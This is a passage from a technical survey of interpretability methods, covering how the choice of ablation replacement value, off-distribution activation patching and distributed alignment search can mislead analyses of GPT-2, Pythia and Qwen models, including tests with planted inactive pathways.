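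The backups are recruited gradually, with no threshold at which they switch on. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' view that the response is a standing property of the network, but not their view that the component was opposing the answer all along.

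Both processes seem to occur in the same ablation. Gong and colleagues measured the direct contributions to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers:

| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight published backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11, but the other heads gained slightly more, 1.17. About two-thirds of that 1.17 came from their net opposition disappearing. Head 10.7, with its large negative gain, is a likely source. These figures include LayerNorm's rescaling, so they don't give exact shares for recruitment and release.

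The two studies reach different conclusions about head 10.6, but they tested it differently, so comparing them requires a common experiment. Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers and found that the head's direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and they present it as a typical dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the outputs of two name movers, measured the head's total effect, and found no reliable gain. A decisive test would reduce all three name movers in steps, starting with the intact model, record each later head's total effect at every step, and then ablate the heads jointly. Repeating the test while changing only the edges from the name movers to one head would show whether that head responds to them directly. The response of IOI head 11.10 was partly indirect, and it became linear only when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

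### How important the removed component was

A small ablation effect means different things under the two accounts. With the counterweight, P causes the subtraction, so ablation correctly measures P's contribution to the output as 0.3, and P's direct effect of 1 overstates its importance. With the backup, P produces the whole output in the intact network, yet ablating it changes nothing. The ablation correctly shows that the network can produce the same output without P, but it doesn't show what P was doing. Freezing the later component recovers P's direct effect of 1 in both cases.

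The difference also matters to anyone trying to remove a behaviour from a model. They have to remove a backup along with the component it replaces, whereas removing a counterweight strengthens the behaviour if any of P remains.

The name movers in GPT-2 small contribute 2.52 directly to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution measures what the model uses when the name movers are present, whereas removing them tests how well it performs without them.

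## Replacement values the network would not produce by itself

Ablating a component always replaces its output with some value. Even deletion does this, because leaving the output out of the residual stream is the same as adding zero. Researchers have to choose the value, and their choice can make the same component look essential or nearly irrelevant.

### Five replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices and add one of their own:

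- **Zero ablation** sets the component's output to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over the task's prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value on another prompt, drawn at random.
- **Counterfactual ablation**, the noising patch of earlier sections, uses its value on the matching corrupted prompt.
- **Optimal ablation**, their proposal, uses the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones on average. They find it by gradient descent.

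A counterfactual value depends on the prompt, so it may preserve some information about the prompt. The other four methods remove all the information the component carried about the prompt.

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose that component A equals 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, that component B always has the same value as A, and that the output is A × B. The natural outputs are then 1 and 9. A researcher replaces A and leaves B alone:

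| Method | Replacement for A | Output when B = 1 (naturally 1) | Output when B = 3 (naturally 9) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 1 or 3 | 3 or 9 | 10 |
| Counterfactual | Value from the other half | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Optimal | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 1.8 |

Zero ablation makes A look more than 20 times as important as optimal ablation does. The optimal constant is above the mean because B multiplies any error in A, which makes the output error larger when B is 3.

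Li and Janson show that the mean is the constant with the lowest squared error if the output depends linearly on A and the multiplier is unrelated to A. Their result doesn't apply here because the multiplier is B, which equals A. The mean can also fail when the output isn't linear in A. If A is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the output is A², the natural output is always 1, but mean ablation gives 0.

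### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt like a different one or enters a state that never arose in training.

A model might rely entirely on component A to answer two prompts with opposite answers, and be certain of both answers. Without A's information, the best output would be 50:50, and the loss (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output) would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts A's value from the other prompt, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. The network produces that value by itself on the other prompt, so spoofing doesn't require an unnatural state.

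No prompt-independent replacement can do less damage than the optimal constant. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average of the damage from many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the least damaging one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing. For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean. By this account, most of the damage from those three standard methods was due to spoofing.

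But replacing a component's output with the optimal constant doesn't necessarily remove everything the component contributes, because the constant can supply whatever is common to all prompts in the task. The constant may also be a value the component never takes, as with 2.8 in the example, and an optimiser may find one that works through an unusual mechanism.

When Li and Janson replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with optimal constants, the best IOI circuit their search found had only 29 per cent less loss than the hand-built circuit of the same size. With the other ablation methods, circuits smaller than the hand-built one had 84 to 85 per cent less loss. Li and Janson conclude that those methods had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it is. Another possible explanation is that tuned constants partly make up for whatever a circuit lacks, which would narrow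 the gap between good circuits and bad ones.

The choice of replacement value also changes where a function appears to be located. Li and Janson corrupted the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 XL, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they used random noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2 per cent of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0 per cent on average. When they used an optimal constant, these figures were 42.6 and 1.7 per cent. The optimal constant locates the effect more sharply, but that alone doesn't show the location is correct, because nobody knows the true location independently.

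### Hidden versions of a treatment

Statisticians require a treatment to be well defined, meaning it has no hidden versions with different effects. In the earlier survey of apple-eaters, "an apple a day" might mean a raw apple or a slice of apple pie. If these affect the heart differently, the rate of disease under do(apple) has no single value until someone specifies the version. "Remove head 9.9" is similarly ambiguous until someone specifies the replacement, for example by setting the head's output at the last token to its average over a particular set of 100 prompts.

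Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the choice of ablation method can matter. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method. They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit, whose published faithfulness of 87 per cent came from mean ablation of whole heads at specified token positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score. Resampling lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, and others gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one.

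Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80 per cent, but averaging the two per-prompt percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network, compiled with Tracr, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the edge seems essential. An earlier benchmark had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and penalized search algorithms that used resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that resampling defines,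 all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. Neither circuit is wrong, because they answer different questions, and only the zero-ablation circuit includes working out the positions. Similarly, in the IOI task, zero ablation tests a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation tests one in which that decision is already given.

In later work, the choice of replacement value matters in some experiments and hardly at all in others. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one stopped this completely and restored ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, means or values matched to each prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested circuits for six tasks in five models with zero ablation, and its conclusions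 held under mean ablation. But *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and warned that a high score can come from removing heads that interfere with the task.

Faithfulness scores may be especially sensitive to replacement values the network would not produce by itself, because measuring faithfulness involves replacing everything outside the circuit at once, which leaves more room for spoofing than removing a few heads.

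Researchers have not settled on one method for choosing replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates circuits with means, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) observes that studies still often leave the replacement value and the reference prompts implicit. Researchers also can't just choose the method with the best scores. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching gave good scores more easily than mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

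### Overlap and unnatural combinations

Overlap is the condition that every value of the cause occurs at every value of the variables held fixed. If nobody with a bad diet ate apples, the survey would have no data on how apples affect such people, and any estimate for them would be an extrapolation. In the example with A and B, the two components are always equal, so no prompt has A = 3 and B = 1. Counterfactual ablation creates this combination, even though A = 3 occurs naturally.

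Li and Janson argue that this is normal inside a network. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so almost every intervention on a single neuron produces a combination with close to zero probability. The standard remedy in research on input features is to draw the replacement from values that occur alongside the features left in place. In the example, A is always 1 when B = 1, so this remedy leaves A unchanged and tests nothing.

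If a survey includes no one with a particular combination of treatment and background characteristics, researchers can't estimate the treatment's effect for people with those characteristics from the data alone. In a neural network, researchers can create the missing combination by replacing activations, but the effect they measure may be irrelevant to how the network behaves on real prompts.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove geometrically that swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural set. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Swaps always stay within the natural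 set only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values can occur. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property.

Such a patch can also appear to confirm a false hypothesis. In one of their examples, a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so these two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The decision flips to match the source of the patch, as if h₂ carried it, but on natural inputs h₃ and h₄ determine the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

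### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues measured how often three intervention methods push activations outside their natural range. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions and in every layer. For the second, they replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction or subspace whose replacement changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. For DAS, they used 1,000 activations from an earlier experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

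Researchers paired each altered activation with the natural activation it should resemble, which for an autoencoder is the original activation. They then computed the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to form another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between natural and altered activations than between two sets of natural activations.

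### Harmless and harmful divergence

Moving an activation far from its natural values may not affect later computation. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. The same can happen in a nonlinear network. Suppose that B is 5 when A is high and 1 when A is low, and that later layers depend only on B's sign. Patching B = 1 into a run where A is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for claims about the computation as a whole. It could still mislead someone studying individual weights, because the products of individual weights and activations can change even when their sum does not.

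Divergence is harmful, in their account, if it activates a hidden pathway, a route to the output that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example is a layer of three units that reads an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄):

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B activations should turn them into class A:

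| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First class B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second class B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

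Both patches succeed, but the first works only through u₃, which is zero on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would see no difference between the two patches.

Grant and colleagues suggest checking the patch by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations. The answer then reverts to B, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the patch's success. But the nearest point is the average of class A, which the network itself assigns to B, as the last row of the table shows. The second patch also fails after the same correction, although it had worked through u₁, a unit that class A normally uses. The network may not process a point between natural activations the way it processes natural ones, which is also a reason for caution about mean ablation.

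A patch can also look safe in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a context signal c. The scores are now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for A, a constant 0.25 for B, and u₃ + c − 1 for C. With c = 0, the first patched activation ties A with B, and the tie-break still gives A. With c = 1, it gives C, which no natural activation in the example produces when c = 1. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and checking the intervention in several contexts.

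### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence with a counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, they average natural activations from inputs where the relevant variables already have the values that the intervention should produce. If h* is this average and ĥ is the altered activation, the loss is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

Adding a small multiple of this loss to DAS training in the 7-billion-parameter model reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of interventions that gave the predicted output.

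In a synthetic task with ten classes, using a version of the loss alone cut the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in how well the directions transferred to these classes. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so the choice of loss may confound this correlation.

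Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways and that they have no general way to recognise harmful divergence. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give a reason to doubt that distance from natural activations could identify it. They planted inactive routes in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those routes. On a task about gendered pronouns, the interventions that did tended to be closer to the nearest natural activation than the successful ones that did not.

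### What an unnatural intervention can show

One reply to these worries is that an unnatural intervention still shows what the network could do. Liu and Chen accept this reply for some claims, such as that changing a subspace is enough to control a behaviour. Someone who steers a model by adding a vector to its activations puts it in an unusual state on purpose, and they need to know what the model does in that state. For them, the practical danger is a change that appears only in contexts they didn't test.

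The reply also holds for claims about which signals a computation uses. In the earlier example of exact copying, only a combination of values that the network would not produce by itself could separate the effects of the two heads. In the cancellation example, changing h₂ alone correctly shows that y falls by 1 for every unit h₂ rises while the rest stays fixed.

Changing h₂ alone doesn't show that h₂ decides between the two answers on natural inputs. A researcher who suspects that h₁ and h₂ always move together can test this by copying both values of 3 into the first activation. Then y = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and the decision doesn't change.

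## Interventions that work through a normally inactive pathway

Patching a whole component is unlikely to activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The risk is greater when an algorithm searches every direction in a layer's activations for one that changes the output, because a direction can score equally well whether it works through an inactive pathway or the network's usual one. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether such searches give misleading results. In 2026, Liu and Chen tested the searches on language models in which they had planted inactive pathways.

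### Patching a direction

Networks often spread one concept over many neurons, so many researchers look for concepts as directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons. To patch a direction v of length 1, a researcher takes a source run and a target run and changes only how far the target's activation extends along v:

h_patched = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v.

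Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from the target run.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training. In the IOI task, for example, a researcher might suspect that GPT-2 small stores whether the repeated name came first or second. The search then works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a location in the network and collects pairs of prompts. For each pair, the suspected algorithm determines which name the model should output if the stored position came from the source and everything else from the target.
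2. Starting from an arbitrary direction, a program patches along it and measures how probable the model makes that name.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the direction to raise this probability. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests the finished direction on new pairs. The share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Grant and colleagues describe the general version, which learns a matrix that converts the whole activation into new coordinates. Each block of coordinates represents one variable of the suspected algorithm. The program swaps one block between runs, then converts the result back to the original coordinates.

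### How two unrelated parts can make a working direction

A patch along a direction works only if the source and target differ along that direction and changing it affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that one part of the direction can meet the first condition and another part the second, even if neither part carries the information to the output in natural runs.

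Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ would affect the output if it were not always zero.

Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. In the plane of h₁ and h₂, the target is at (1, 0) and the source at (5, 0). The diagonal direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The source extends 5/√2 along it and the target 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2). This moves the target to (3, 2), and h₂ now has a value it never has on any input. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced x:

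| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, even though patching the diagonal, which lies in their plane, does. A subspace can therefore appear to carry a signal that the larger space containing it does not.

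The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. Let d be a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on later computation, and let r be a dormant direction, which has an effect but doesn't vary. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. If v = (d + r)/√2 and the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, then Wd = 0 and the patched result is

W h_patched = W h_target + ½ (d · h_source − d · h_target) W r.

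The difference between the two runs comes entirely from d, and the effect on the output comes entirely from r. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal parts of d and r give the strongest effect.

### The MLP between two groups of heads

In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three-quarters of the total, are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them have no effect on the layer's output.

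Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the IOI task. It sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. The researchers ran DAS on the MLP's neurons at the last token, and separately on the residual stream after layer 8, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

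| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the MLP, the output matrix determines exactly which part has an effect. No direction in the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so there they used what the name movers' queries read as a stand-in.)

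Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP even helps the model slightly. The residual stream direction passes both checks, and only the S-inhibition heads write a value along it that depends on the order of the names. DAS had therefore found a genuine direction in the residual stream and a misleading one in the MLP.

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The result also does not depend on searching for a single direction. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62 per cent of the logit difference, compared with 17 per cent when its two parts were patched as separate dimensions. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect in an MLP with random weights, which could not have learned anything about names. In that test,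 the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output was added to the real MLP's output.

This supports their argument that such directions are common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, every MLP between them receives the signal, so some combination of its neurons will usually vary with that signal. The MLP can also write in almost any direction in the stream, so some combination of neurons could send the same signal onwards. Adding these two combinations gives a direction that appears to carry the signal.

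### Editing facts

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer for each pair. Patching along this direction at the subject's last token often made the model output the other fact's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

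A patch of this kind closely resembles an edit made by ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by replacing an MLP's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an activation x, the edit adds (b · x)a to the layer's output, while a patch along a direction v adds a multiple of Wv. Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch has an edit with the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. Conversely, they closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with a slightly more general intervention along one direction. This intervention barely raised the new answer's probability when they removed its disconnected part.

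A dormant pathway could explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway isn't a flaw in the edit, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept that such directions will be common but object to calling them illusions. Natural activations vary in whatever directions earlier layers produce, and these can include directions that the next layer ignores. A good representation can therefore have a large disconnected part.

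To show this, they test h₃, the genuine route in the three-unit network, by removing its disconnected part. The output depends only on how far h extends along (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction along this vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, so the genuine direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading diagonal keeps 40 per cent.

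These figures come from leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original experiments did, restores the full effect and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the diagonal, because both directions have the same readable part once rescaled. Their conclusion about this network is still right, since neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction. The test can be more informative in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

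Their second objection is that the misleading direction in GPT-2 barely works, changing the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream direction. They point out that the logit difference can halve without any answer changing, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability. Makelov and colleagues respond that four heads write the position signal and three main heads read it, so changing one component will rarely reverse the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' experiments support this response. DAS scored 0 per cent on each individual head in layer 8, even though two of them are S-inhibition heads that help carry the signal.

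The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues would not endorse this design, because it provides little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. The criticism does not affect the IOI result, which held on new prompts.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about how to describe the network. In the three-unit example, h₁ and h₂ can be rewritten as two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both vary with x, and they contribute x and −x to the output. Described this way, the network has three active routes that sum to x − x + x, and the patch changes one of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one valid abstraction. Makelov and colleagues accept the algebra but doubt that nearly every MLP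 between two communicating components contains useful signals that cancel exactly. They also treat attention heads and MLPs as separate units because much other research suggests that they have different functions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the original paper, kept the word "illusion". Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. The patch supports the claim that changing this direction can change the model's answer. It isn't evidence that the MLP sends the name movers the repeated name's position, because the MLP's output hardly varies with that position without the patch.

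### Planting inactive pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions use the wrong route. Liu and Chen solved this by adding pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, subject–verb agreement, the model completes "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, the gender task, it completes "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". They ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations.

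Each planted unit reads one direction u in the input x to a later MLP layer and has the activation

max(0, u · x − b).

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 3 and b is 3.2, the unit is at zero on every prompt, but an intervention that pushes u · x to 4 switches it on at 0.8. The added units therefore leave the model's natural answers unchanged. Each configuration with planted pathways had 24 of these units, in one of four versions:

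- **Silent:** new units write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If the intervention had produced the predicted answer but the answer reversed in the repeat, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

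The first test was whether distance from natural activations could identify these cases. One measure was the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other was the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). Each was scored by AUROC (also called AUC), which here measures how well distance ranks wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every version of the pathways. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

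Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary change alter the answer, while the genuine route often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the planted pathways. Distance did better when they scored all interventions, including failures, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84 for detecting those in which a planted pathway supplied most of the margin between the answers. Researchers can therefore use distance to flag unusual interventions, but not to decide which successes to trust.

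### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, the logit difference in its favour.
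3. Run it again, but move any neuron outside its range for that answer to the nearest end of the range. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected signals.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on natural prompts. If the margin rises, the score is zero.

Suppose an intervention produces a margin of 4 in favour of "are", correcting the neurons reduces the margin to 1, and the typical margin is 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. An unusual activation that has no effect on later layers scores zero, because correcting the neurons doesn't change the margin.

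HPC needs no information about where the planted units are. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. The silent result is close to guaranteed, because a planted unit's natural range is zero, so the correction switches it off. That is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The hijack and distributed results are more informative, since these pathways act through neurons that are also active naturally. On these two pathways, a stricter version of HPC that corrected only rarely active neurons had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.77.

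The test is weak on in-range pathways. Suppose two neurons can each take any value from 0 to 1, but their sum never exceeds 1 on natural prompts. An intervention that sets both to 1 creates an unnatural combination, but HPC has nothing to correct because each value is within its own range. On the three larger models, HPC's AUROC for in-range pathways fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.94 for agreement but only 0.54 for gender.

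A variant first moves each layer's activation towards combinations found in the 30 nearest natural activations. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the AUROC remained at 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers cannot yet rely on the variant to find this kind of pathway.

### Why optimised interventions are more exposed

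Liu and Chen then trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. They also ran a restricted version, which could not use the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions held the whole genuine signal, any success would have to come from somewhere else. The table shows the share of successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin, for the silent, hijack and distributed versions:

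| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, gender | Restricted DAS, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% | 100% | 45–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% | 20–25% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% | 50–51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Restricted DAS succeeded on only 8 to 26 per cent of gender examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had any success in only 6 or 7 of the 24 configurations for each task and version. In unrestricted searches, the shares were lower for agreement in GPT-2 small, which fits Liu and Chen's view that DAS uses a planted pathway when the natural signal is harder to exploit. DAS used in-range pathways less, with shares of 6 to 25 per cent on the gender task.

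Unlike ordinary patching of a whole component, DAS searches over many directions and selects one for its effect on the output. Its training objective rewards the predicted answer regardless of which pathway produces it, so DAS can select a direction that works through a dormant pathway. Testing on new prompts does not rule this out, because a dormant pathway can work just as reliably on those.

Searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, also gives less protection than they hoped. All information at a token must pass through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send a signal around the patch. They argue that a direction there therefore cannot be dormant and still affect the output. This rules out the problem they found in the MLP, where the signal bypasses the patched layer. But Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, and DAS still found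 directions that switched on pathways in later layers. These pathways were artificial, but they show that patching at a bottleneck does not by itself prevent an intervention from working through a normally inactive pathway.

Changing the training objective helped in GPT-2 small. Liu and Chen added a penalty for later MLP activations that were far from those on natural prompts with the same answer. On the gender task, the share of successes that depended mainly on the three more visible kinds of pathway fell from 98.5–100 per cent to 4.5–4.7 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't help restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still depended mainly on the planted pathways in 92 to 100 per cent of its remaining successes.

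### Signs of the problem in unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways can test whether a detector works and whether a search will use an inactive route when one exists. Because Liu and Chen chose the number and strength of their planted pathways, their results can't show how often networks develop such routes in training or how strong natural ones are.

They therefore also applied HPC to the four models without any additions, and included the IOI task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successful interventions that scored above 1, which means that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical margin. These made up at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task for whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded only the direction of greatest variation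 and the one that ordinary DAS had found, and none of these successes scored above 1. Restricted DAS probably succeeded because the genuine signal extends into the directions that remained available, so a success under restriction isn't by itself evidence of a hidden pathway.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes scored above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded the direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 when they excluded the top four, about 30 per cent in each case. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token and involved naturally active neurons that had moved outside their usual ranges.

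Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody planted anything in this model, so there is no known answer to check them against. Later layers may react to the correction, as they do in self-repair, which can inflate the score. The natural ranges also come from a narrow set of sentence templates, so activity outside those ranges might be ordinary in other text.

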